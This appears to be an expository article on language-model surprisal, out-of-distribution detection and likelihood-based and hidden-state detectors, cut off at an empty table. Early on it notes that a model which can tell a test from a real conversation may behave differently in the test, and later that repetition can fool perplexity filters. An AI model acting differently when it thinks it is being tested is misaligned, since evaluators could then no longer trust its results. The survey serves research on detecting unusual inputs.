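# Whether language models have expectations about their inputs, and how to test a chatbot for awareness of unusual ones

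## What expectation and out-of-distribution mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Because of these probabilities, people readily describe a model as expecting some inputs and being surprised by others. It is unclear how much this description implies, because a model could give a message a very low probability without registering that the message is odd, answering any differently, or being able to tell the user about it.

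The difference matters in practice. A chatbot that could flag unfamiliar input would warn users when its answers are least reliable. And a model that can tell an artificial test from a real conversation may behave differently in the test.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, each a word or part of a word. For example, the older model GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t" (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*). Given the tokens so far, a language model produces a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

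Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is in place, the model computes a fresh distribution: "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04, "of" 0.02. To get the probability of two tokens in a row, one multiplies:

- "all the": 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34
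- "all of": 0.44 × 0.02 ≈ 0.009

Continuing this multiplication from the first token of a text to the last, and then multiplying by the probability that the text ends there, gives the probability of the whole text.

Such products shrink towards zero as texts get longer, so researchers work with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. In this example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, "the" after it has 0.38 bits, and "of" in the same place has 5.64 bits. A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal has no upper limit. When surprisal is in bits, perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, which gives 1.7 for "all the" and 10.7 for "all of". A perplexity of 10.7 means that the model predicted the text as poorly, on average, as if it had spread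 its probability evenly over 10.7 tokens.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is before the token arrives. It is the average surprisal the next token would have if the model's probabilities were right. After "So long and thanks for all", the entropy is about 1.02 bits, and the surprisal of "of" is more than five times that.

### Layers, hidden states and probes

Most current chatbots use a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers. Small transformers have around ten layers and very large ones a hundred or more, according to nostalgebraist's blog post *information flow in transformers*. Each token enters the bottom layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer gathers information from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, a step called attention, then uses the result to update the token's vector. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called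 a hidden state, or activation. At the top, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

The hidden states contain much information that doesn't show up in those probabilities. Researchers look for it by training probes, which are small classifiers that use the hidden states to predict some property of a text, such as whether it is in French. A probe that works shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Probes also have their own training data and are least reliable on unfamiliar input, which makes it hard to use them to recognise such input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they perform poorly on long inputs and on conversations with several turns.

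### What training asks a model to predict

Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens in the case of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The training error for each token is its surprisal, and training adjusts the network to reduce this error. During pre-training, every token contributes to the error, whether it belongs to a question, an answer or a line of code.

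Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. Developers feed the model conversations in a chat template, a format in which special tokens mark where a user's or assistant's turn begins and ends. They usually apply loss masking as well, which leaves the user's tokens out of the training error. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training conversations, writes the masked error as

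L = − Σ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where mⱼ is 1 if token tⱼ belongs to the assistant's reply and 0 if it does not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model has to learn to answer, and computing the error on questions wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The masked version is the most common one, as Renduchintala (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, notes, but it has rivals. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) trains on the instruction and the reply alike. By Renduchintala's account this helps only when long prompts go with short replies or when training examples are few.

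With masking, the model is no longer trained to predict the user's words, but those words still pass through every layer, and the reply depends on their hidden states. The model may also retain what it learned in pre-training about how people write. Chat models made to write the user's turn provide some evidence that it does.

The lopsided training affects the model's predictions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) ran conversations with five chat models and found that next-word predictions had much lower entropy, meaning they were more certain, in the assistant's turns than in the user's. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies, which is close to certainty, and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

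### When an input counts as out-of-distribution

In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data in a stated reference distribution, and in-distribution when it resembles that data. For example, a photograph of a cat is OOD for an image classifier that learned to name dog breeds from photographs of dogs. The training set contains no cats, and any breed the classifier names will be wrong.

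A chatbot has no such edge, because its inputs all consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and training covered nearly every one of them. If a string of tokens counted as OOD whenever it never occurred in the training data, almost everything anyone writes would be OOD. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built a searchable index of the Pile, a training set of 334 billion tokens, and looked up text that people had written after its collection date. Only 5% of two-token sequences were new, but 98% of ten-token sequences and all hundred-token sequences were. The text came from Reddit and scientific papers, both of which the Pile already covers well, so these were new strings of a familiar kind.

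Models can also respond sensibly to content that cannot have been in their training data. Suppose someone defines a "fnurzle" as a pink, round, noisy, corrugated glass object 2.5 inches across, and asks what would happen if they let go of one in the living room. A chatbot will answer that it would probably shatter. A definition of "out-of-distribution" that covers this question would also cover most of the e-mails people write each day, so it is too broad to be useful.

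Looser definitions count an input as out-of-distribution if it does not resemble the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, lists changes of language, subject area and task as the shifts that hurt language models, and warns of abrupt decline in performance when the input moves into another language or highly specialised jargon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that broad pre-training makes many subjects more familiar to a model, but can also make the model look robust only because a test resembles the training text, when it still fails if the goal, the tools or the rules of the exchange change. A prompt in ordinary English can therefore pose a task that is new to the model.

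One way around this difficulty is to train a model on data the experimenter knows completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a small model and a corpus of machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos, so any typo would be new to the model. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial chatbot can do the same for that chatbot.

What remains is to state the reference distribution each time. For a chatbot there are three candidates: pre-training text, the prompts that developers used in post-training, and the messages that real users send. The same prompt can be usual under one and unusual under another. Merrill and colleagues found a 64-token passage, the opening of the Apache software licence as programmers paste it into source files, about 45,000 times in the Pile. Against pre-training text hardly anything could be more usual, and a model can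 be expected to predict it almost word for word. As the whole of a user's first message, with no question attached, it would be strange, and a human assistant would write back to ask what the sender wanted. Perplexity would rate the message as familiar. (Even against pre-training text, a low perplexity does not guarantee that an input is typical.)

Post-training prompts can also differ from real users' messages. Developers post-train models on many exercises with checkable answers that few customers would ever type, so a prompt might closely resemble the post-training data and still be unlike a real request.

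### Two senses of "expectation"

On the more modest view, having an expectation means having a probability distribution over what comes next. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have used the word this way for a quarter of a century. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, Hale (2001) proposed that the mental load of reading a word is its surprisal given the words before it, and used a parser to predict reading times from that surprisal.

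In *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, Levy (2007) showed why surprisal might be the right quantity. Suppose a reader, partway through a sentence, holds a probability for each complete analysis the sentence might turn out to have. The next word rules out some analyses, and the probability of each remaining one is divided by the probability of the word. If the remaining analyses held a quarter of the total probability, each becomes four times as probable. The relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one, is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is exactly the surprisal of the word. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the last word rules out the analysis that nearly every reader has settled on, so the update is large.

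Levy concluded that a reader need not calculate expectations about coming words as a separate step, because they are implicit in the reader's partial analysis of the sentence. This supports the modest view. If implicit expectations count as expectations in people, a network that outputs an explicit distribution at every token seems to qualify easily. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) also attributes expectations to networks. It treats surprisal as a network's counterpart of reading time and uses it to examine the network's expectations about grammar.

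The more demanding view reserves the word "expectation" for a state whose violation the system notices, so that it then behaves differently. The argument is that assigning probabilities isn't enough. A printed table of how often each word follows each other word also gives a distribution and a surprisal for every word in a text, but the person using the table does the comparing, and nobody supposes that the table expects anything. Some researchers who use surprisal as a tool are careful about how they describe it. For example, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) specifies that it calls a model "surprised" only in the information-theoretic sense.

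Surprisal theory gives some support to the demanding view. It assigns each word a number, its surprisal, and predicts that people read more slowly when that number is higher. A standard transformer doesn't automatically slow down in this way, because it sends every token through the same layers however improbable the token was. If surprise has an effect in a language model, it has to appear in the hidden states or in the model's later output.

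The number is also weak evidence of how the model produced it. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared how the probabilities of sentence endings developed across the layers of several small models. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M correlated at 0.92, but they built up gradually in Pythia, while much of the change in GPT-2 came at the last step.

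Hidden states can deviate in ways that surprisal doesn't measure. In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) drew a straight line through GPT-2's hidden states for the last three words and measured how far the state for the next word landed from that line. On a corpus of stories, this distance had almost no correlation with surprisal (r = 0.044), but it predicted, independently of surprisal, where human readers slowed down. The effect was small compared with that of surprisal. Because Barenholtz computed the distance from outside the model and used it to predict human reading times, the result leaves open whether GPT-2 does anything with such deviations.

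A defender of the modest view can reply that requiring noticing is too strict, since readers are hardly ever aware of the few extra milliseconds they spend on an unlikely word. That is a fair objection to making conscious awareness part of the definition. But the unlikely word still slows the reader down, and it has no such effect on a table of word counts. The reply is therefore a reason to distinguish an effect on processing from the ability to report it, since "noticing" can mean either. It doesn't show that a probability distribution alone is enough for expectation.

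### What a transformer can compare

An input can violate an expectation inside the model only if some part of the model compares the input with what was likely. The transformer's design limits where this comparison can happen.

When a language model processes "is" in the prompt "The capital of France is Tokyo", its top layer should produce a distribution with "Paris" well ahead. But the user has already supplied the next token, and the program that runs the model uses only the prediction at the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. It discards the earlier predictions and doesn't calculate a surprisal for "Tokyo" unless someone asks for it.

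The network also can't use the finished prediction when it reaches "Tokyo". At each layer, attention reads only what the layers below have produced for the earlier tokens, so the top-layer state for "is" feeds only the unembedding. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a limitation of the design, because when a model generates text token by token, the higher-level states of earlier tokens already exist but go unused. nostalgebraist explains that the restriction allows fast training, because the hardware can process all the tokens of a text at once, layer by layer. It couldn't do this if the bottom layer for one token had to wait for the top layer of the token before it.

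An unfinished prediction can still reach later tokens, though. The logit lens shows such predictions by applying the unembedding at intermediate layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes predictions as usually diffuse in early layers and sharp by the end. According to *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025), the right next token has often formed by roughly the middle layers, and later layers mostly raise its probability. Suppose that in an 80-layer model, "Paris" is already the leading prediction at the token "is" by layer 40. From layer 41 on, attention at "Tokyo" can retrieve that state so that it can be compared with the actual token, with half the network still to go. The upper layers at "Tokyo" could also work out what belongs there directly from "capital" and "France", without using the stored prediction.

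This picture relies on the logit lens, which is imprecise. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows what a hidden state contains, not what the model uses, and the top token at layer 10 may not stay on top in later layers. The lens also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top choice in more than half the layers was often the token the model had last read. Models probably also differ in how much of an early prediction a later token can use. If GPT-2 sharpens its predictions mainly at the last step, as the comparison by Buxó-Lugo and colleagues suggests, its later tokens have less of an early prediction to use than Pythia's do.

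A network can therefore compare its predictions with the actual input, but whether it does depends on whether training rewarded the comparison. There is some reason to think it did, because surprise helps predict what comes next. For example, one misspelling makes another more likely, and a sudden foreign word may begin a quotation. Training also shapes each token's hidden states largely by how useful they are for predicting later tokens, and a long text has many later tokens. But a network could get much of the same benefit by responding directly to the misspelling or the foreign word, without a general signal of surprise.

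Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a signal in Llama-3.1-70B. They sorted hidden states by the surprisal of the token that had just come in, averaged the states within each group, and found that the averages lay in order along a curve. They also appended single tokens of varying probability to a fixed text and recorded the entropy of the next prediction. Writing S for the surprisal of the added token, H for the entropy before it and ΔH for the change in entropy, they found roughly

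ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

with a positive a, so that a token more surprising than the model's own uncertainty would suggest made the next prediction less certain. By itself this is weak evidence. An odd word leaves behind an odd text, and odd texts are hard to continue whether or not anything has registered the oddity. The stronger test was steering, in which the researchers changed the hidden states directly and left the words alone. Moving them towards the high-surprise averages raised the entropy of the output, and moving them towards the low-surprise averages reduced it.

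So at least one model encodes how surprising the last token was and uses that information. The finding is about single tokens in a model well behind the current frontier. It does not by itself show that a model does the same for a whole message that is unusual but made of easily predicted words, like the licence text.

The network performs the same computation whether it is processing supplied text or generating text, and *Notes on Transformer Consciousness* observes that no component can detect which of the two is happening. But each token the model generates becomes input to the bottom layer, a loop that does not exist while the model processes the prompt. If the reply opens with "That is not right", a conclusion from the top layer becomes text that every layer can use for the rest of the reply.

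### Four questions about an unusual input

Input awareness is a model's own use or report of the fact that an input is unusual. The evidence on it is easy to misread because researchers use the language of surprise to describe experiments that measure quite different things. We can tell these experiments apart by asking four questions.

| Question | How researchers find out | What a positive answer leaves open |
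|---|---|---|
| What probability does the model assign to the input? | Add up the surprisals from its output | Whether anything inside the model registers the number |
| Do the hidden states encode that the input is unusual? | Train a probe, or compare states for usual and unusual inputs | Whether the rest of the network draws on it |
| Does the model use this information? | Steer the hidden states and see whether behaviour changes | Whether the model can put it into words |
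| Can the model report it? | Ask | Whether the report draws on the model's own states or only on the text |

Evidence that a model encodes a quantity does not show that the model uses it. In the same experiments on Llama, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the hidden states tracked the entropy of the model's coming prediction as well as the surprise of the incoming token. A researcher with only a probe might have concluded that the model was monitoring its uncertainty. But when they steered along the curve for this entropy, over a range of 0.93 nats, the output entropy in chats moved by only 0.04 nats, so the output hardly depended on the encoded information.

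What a model reports can differ from both of the other measurements. When asked, the same model could often say whether someone else had written the opening of its reply, but its answer depended on information outside the directions that encoded surprise. A correct report is also ambiguous in a way that the other measurements are not. If a chatbot remarks that "Tokyo" is odd after "The capital of France is", any reader could have said the same, so the remark alone doesn't show that the model consulted anything beyond the text.

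## Why a high likelihood does not mean a familiar input

The simplest way to look for unfamiliar inputs is to compute the probability a model assigns to each one, called its likelihood, and treat a low value as a warning. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994. The method assumes, plausibly, that because training raises the likelihood of the training data, other kinds of data will have a lower likelihood. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind found large and systematic exceptions to this assumption.

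### The reversal in image models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of pictures that were not in the training set, in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Other CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers, from a collection called SVHN, averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per picture.

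The same thing happened with other pairs. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST), at 1.83 bits against 2.96 for clothing, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, gave a higher likelihood to house numbers. The type of model made little difference. Glow converts a picture into noise through reversible steps, which allows an exact calculation of its likelihood. A variational autoencoder compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and PixelCNN predicts a picture one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts text. Both of these also showed the reversal on the two pairs tested, clothing against digits and CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't remove it.

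However, the effect ran in one direction only. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offered accounts for this asymmetry. For a single pixel value, and for two sets of pictures with the same mean, they approximated the gap in average log-likelihood as

gap ≈ ½ · c · (v_new − v_train)

where v is the variance of each set and c is the curvature of the model's log-likelihood at the mean. Near a peak the curvature is negative. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so the bracket is negative too and the gap comes out positive. In other words, the house numbers lie closer to the centre of the distribution than the training pictures do.

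The approximation is crude, and the researchers worked it out in full only for a simplified version of Glow. But it implied that making pictures greyer, which reduces their variance, would raise their likelihood, and when they tested this, it did. Pictures of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per value under the CIFAR-10 model.

### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

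A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives a higher likelihood to house numbers than to its own training data. Similarly, if a coin is biased towards heads, the most likely single sequence is all heads, but a long series of flips will almost never produce it.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, each head has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and each tail 3.32 bits. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a surprisal of 100 × 0.152 ≈ 15 bits. Any particular sequence with ten tails has a surprisal of 90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.32 ≈ 47 bits, which makes it about 3.5 billion times less probable. Yet all heads comes up only once in roughly 38,000 attempts, while between five and fifteen tails come up about 94% of the time. This is because there are about 17 trillion sequences with exactly ten tails, which together have a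 probability of 13%, and only one sequence with none.

Information theorists call the sequences whose surprisal is close to the average the typical set. With many tosses, nearly all the probability lies in this set, and the most probable sequence lies outside it. The same holds for a bell curve in many dimensions. The density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about σ√d from it, where d is the number of dimensions and σ is the standard deviation in each. For a picture with 3,072 values, that is about 55 standard deviations. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed this as the cause of the reversal. They reported that Choi and colleagues had considered typicality but concluded that it was not a crucial factor.

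Prompts can resemble the all-heads sequence. Suppose a user sends a chatbot only the word "apple", repeated 1,700 times. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that models give a sentence a higher probability the more often it has already appeared, especially if it was probable to begin with. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that in larger models, repetition raised the probability of even random-token sentences from near zero to near 1. If the first "apple" has a surprisal of 15 bits, the next ten add 20 bits in total, and each later one adds 0.01, the whole message has a surprisal of about 52 bits, or 0.03 bits per token. Its perplexity is 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, even though few users would ever send such a message. A filter that blocks prompts with a high perplexity would let it through.

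An input that is easy to predict can still be hard for a model to handle. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) asked current models to copy strings of characters. They copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones, where the neighbouring text doesn't show how far along the string the model is. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5 returned 112 empty replies: 69 for strings of one repeated character, 43 for moderately repetitive strings and none for random ones.

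### Testing for typicality

If typical inputs have a surprisal near the average, a detector should flag inputs that are too predictable as well as those that are not predictable enough. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues built in 2019 takes a batch of M inputs and computes

T = | (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average surprisal of the training data. It flags the batch if T exceeds a threshold, which they set using held-out data of the familiar kind. For the coin, H is about 47 bits, so a sequence of 100 heads gives T ≈ 32 and stands out.

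The test worked well on batches. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But T depends only on an average, so it can miss unusual inputs. Ten tails followed by 90 heads would be a very odd result for a coin, but its surprisal is exactly typical and T is zero. The same problem can occur with real data. Under a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 pictures peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces, so no threshold could separate them. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, even with 150 pictures in each batch.

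A chatbot also has to judge one message at a time. A typicality test would flag the 1,700 apples, and probably the software licence from the previous section. But real messages include code, poems, shopping lists and pasted contracts, so their average surprisal presumably varies a great deal. The range of normal values would have to be wide, and the test would miss a strange message that was moderately predictable because it would fall within that range.

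### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave a different explanation. They noticed that most of the likelihood of a clothing or digit picture comes from its black background, and that digit pictures have more black background. The share of black pixels in a picture correlated at 0.85 with its likelihood. They found a similar problem with a model of bacterial DNA, whose likelihoods depended heavily on what share of the letters in a sequence were G or C.

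Their remedy was to train a second model on corrupted copies of the same data, in which a random 10% to 20% or so of the pixels or letters had changed. Corruption destroys the shape of a shoe but leaves the overall amount of black much as it was, so the second model learns mainly the background. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

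If an input consists of a background part and a meaningful part that are independent, and both models predict the background equally well, the background cancels out and the score depends only on the meaningful part. A low score marks the input as unusual.

Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unusual input as more unusual than a random usual one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and a value near 0 means the detector almost always rates the usual input as more unusual. With clothing images as the usual inputs and digits as the unusual ones, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.089 and the ratio had 0.994. With CIFAR-10 images as the usual inputs and house numbers as the unusual ones, the ratio raised AUROC from 0.095 to 0.93. The improvement was smaller on DNA from bacteria discovered after the training data ended, from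 0.626 to 0.755.

The results depend on the background model, however. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using another set of unfamiliar data, although they showed that simulated data would also work. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested four ways of corrupting the pictures on the task of telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, and the AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Even with the best of the four, the AUROC fell from 0.995 when the house numbers were very dark to 0.312 when they were very bright.

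This work is old and its models are tiny by current standards, but researchers still study the reversal. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that it is especially pronounced when the training data are more complex than the unfamiliar data, and that partly trained models mostly detect unfamiliar pictures better than fully trained ones. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood itself is not at fault. They computed it from the internal representations of a pre-trained image network instead of from pixels, and it did about as well as the leading detectors. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare in tables of data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric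 for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that nearly all the repairs still reduce an input to one or a few numbers derived from its overall likelihood.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Language models come with a ready-made background model. Developers often fine-tune a general model on a narrower body of text, and the general model, or base, remains available for comparison. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the ratio

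S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or raised its probability less than that of other texts, which suggests that the text is unlike the fine-tuning data. If we knew the true distribution of unusual inputs, the best possible test would be to divide the probability of x under that distribution by its probability under the distribution of usual inputs. Using likelihood alone is equivalent to using this ratio with a background model that treats every string as equally probable. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so this is a poor guess about what people will send.

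The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on newsgroup posts and tested it on short sentences from film reviews. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, as complete a reversal as any in the image experiments. This happened because the newsgroup posts were much longer, and a longer text has more surprisals to add up, which tends to lower its likelihood. Perplexity avoids this problem because it averages over tokens. The ratio also avoided it, with an AUROC of 1.000.

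The ratio did worse when the unusual texts were not ordinary language. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings to get past filters, and the base model also assigns these low probability, which makes the ratio much less informative. On spam, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.866 with the ratio and 0.960 with plain likelihood. The ratio also did poorly on short questions. For a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on general yes-or-no questions had an AUROC of 0.13. Letting the model answer and computing the ratio on the answer, given the question, raised this to 0.75, because the model tended to respond to such questions with pointless arithmetic. For a legal model on the same questions, however, this method reached only 0.13, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.89.

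If a chatbot's developers masked the user's tokens during post-training, the chatbot was not trained to assign its usual prompts a higher probability than the base model does. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a prompt may then reflect side effects of training more than the prompt's similarity to those used in post-training. To calculate the ratio, an outsider also needs the probabilities from both models, which the makers of commercial chatbots seldom provide.

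### Shifts of background and shifts of meaning

A text can be unusual in its style and setting or in what it is about, and the two kinds require different detectors. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al., 2021) makes this distinction for systems that sort texts into categories. A background shift changes features that do not affect which category is correct. For example, a system that has learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones might receive book reviews, in which "beautifully" is still praise. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the category, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers.

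One study compared the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with a classifier's confidence, which is the probability the classifier gave to its top category. The table shows the AUROC for some of the study's pairs.

| Usual texts | Unusual texts | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Long film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
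| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries of four kinds | Entries of ten other kinds | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Pairs of sentences to compare | The same, with "and true is true" added five times | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 |

Perplexity was better than the classifier at detecting all but one of the background shifts between data sets, while the classifier was better at detecting semantic shifts. This is because perplexity depends on every word, including the many that are irrelevant to the text's point, which a classifier learns to ignore. A classifier may therefore be justifiably confident about a review from an unfamiliar field if it can still tell praise from complaint.

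In the last row, repetition made the altered texts look more familiar than the originals, and Arora and colleagues warned that an attacker could exploit this. Perplexity also failed to detect small changes. When one of the sentences contained a misspelling, its AUROC was 0.439, slightly worse than guessing.

These were small models, and a larger classifier nearly closed the gap on the background shift where it was tested. But the distinction between background and semantic shifts also applies to chatbots, and it is discouraging for perplexity because many of the prompts that a chatbot would most usefully flag are odd requests in ordinary English, which are closer to semantic shifts. A chatbot writing free text also has no fixed list of categories, so it has no direct equivalent of the classifier's confidence.

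### Whether a text was in the training data

In the narrowest sense, an input is familiar if the model was trained on that exact text. Membership inference tries to establish this from the model's behaviour, usually to settle copyright disputes or to find out whether a test leaked into the training data. Models tend to give a higher likelihood to text they were trained on, but *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes that texts inside and outside a huge training set overlap so much that this signal is difficult to isolate.

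Many earlier successes at detecting training data were also doubtful. Researchers often compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with later ones, which differ in topic and vocabulary anyway. Das and colleagues showed that classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published methods on several such comparisons.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided the problem with an experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with some of the text replaced. They had paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and they randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs to include in the training data. For comparison, they used the official model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

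For documents inserted once, the likelihood under the trained model had an AUROC of 0.519, barely better than guessing. The best score that needed no second model compares each token's log-probability with its expected value under the model's own distribution, and it reached 0.566. Banaei and colleagues conclude that such scores mainly measure how difficult a text is, so they are of little use for telling apart texts of equal difficulty.

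Training on a document did raise the probability of its tokens, by about 2% each on average, and in 85% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. Dividing by the twin's likelihood, another likelihood ratio, raised the AUROC to 0.767. But at a threshold that misclassified 1% of unseen documents as seen, this ratio identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Nobody outside such an experiment has a twin to compare with, either. Detection is difficult partly because training on some documents also makes similar ones more probable. Scientific papers that were never inserted gained 0.042 nats per token from the insertion of other documents, most of them scientific papers. Being inserted added only another 0.023 nats per token.

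Some texts were easier to detect. Using the twin and a threshold of their own, 52% of short, formulaic posts from question-and-answer sites were detectable. For papers inserted eight times, the figure was 79%, though it rests on only about 100 pairs. Evidence can also be combined across a collection, and 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of showing that training had included the set. Post-training removed only about a tenth of the average effect.

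Banaei and colleagues tested one small model, using only methods based on token probabilities. Exposure to a text might leave a clearer trace in a model's activations, which they did not examine.

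## Detectors built on a model's hidden states

An unfamiliar input might stand out in a model's hidden states even when its likelihood looks ordinary. Researchers test for this by recording the hidden states for a set of usual inputs and measuring how far a new input's hidden states are from them. Many of these methods were developed for classifiers and must be adapted for models that write free text.

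### A news summariser given other kinds of text

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with very short summaries. They then gave it texts from five other collections. Two of these, CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom, also contained news, with Newsroom covering 38 publications. The other three contained Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat dialogues.

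The summariser sometimes failed badly even on news. One article described a man who fled the police by jumping into a Missouri creek in his underwear, and the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted". It produced the same sentence for a story about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible score.

Ren and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar articles from the perplexity of the model's summaries, since a model should be less confident about those. The AUROC for telling CNN/Daily Mail articles from BBC ones was 0.424, which is worse than guessing. On average, the model was slightly more confident about the unfamiliar articles.

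They then turned to the hidden states. PEGASUS has an encoder, which processes the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. For each article, they averaged the encoder's top-layer hidden states h over its L tokens to get one vector:

z = (1/L) · Σ hᵢ

Doing this for 10,000 BBC articles gave a cloud of points, to which they fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, with mean μ and covariance C. The Mahalanobis distance of a new article from this cloud is

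MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance makes the distance depend on how much BBC articles normally vary in each direction. Suppose they vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An article 1 unit from the mean in the first direction gets a distance of 0.01, and an article 1 unit away in the second gets 100.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, which they fitted to 10,000 general web pages:

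RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD_web(z)

This applies the previous section's likelihood ratio to hidden states, because the Mahalanobis distance is, apart from constants, a negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian. A positive score means roughly that the article is more like the web at large than like BBC news. Ren and colleagues used the decoder's hidden states to compute the same distances for the summaries. They also trained a simple classifier to tell BBC articles from web pages. The table gives the AUROC for each.

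| Unusual texts | Perplexity of summary | MD of article | RMD of article | RMD of summary | Classifier on article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
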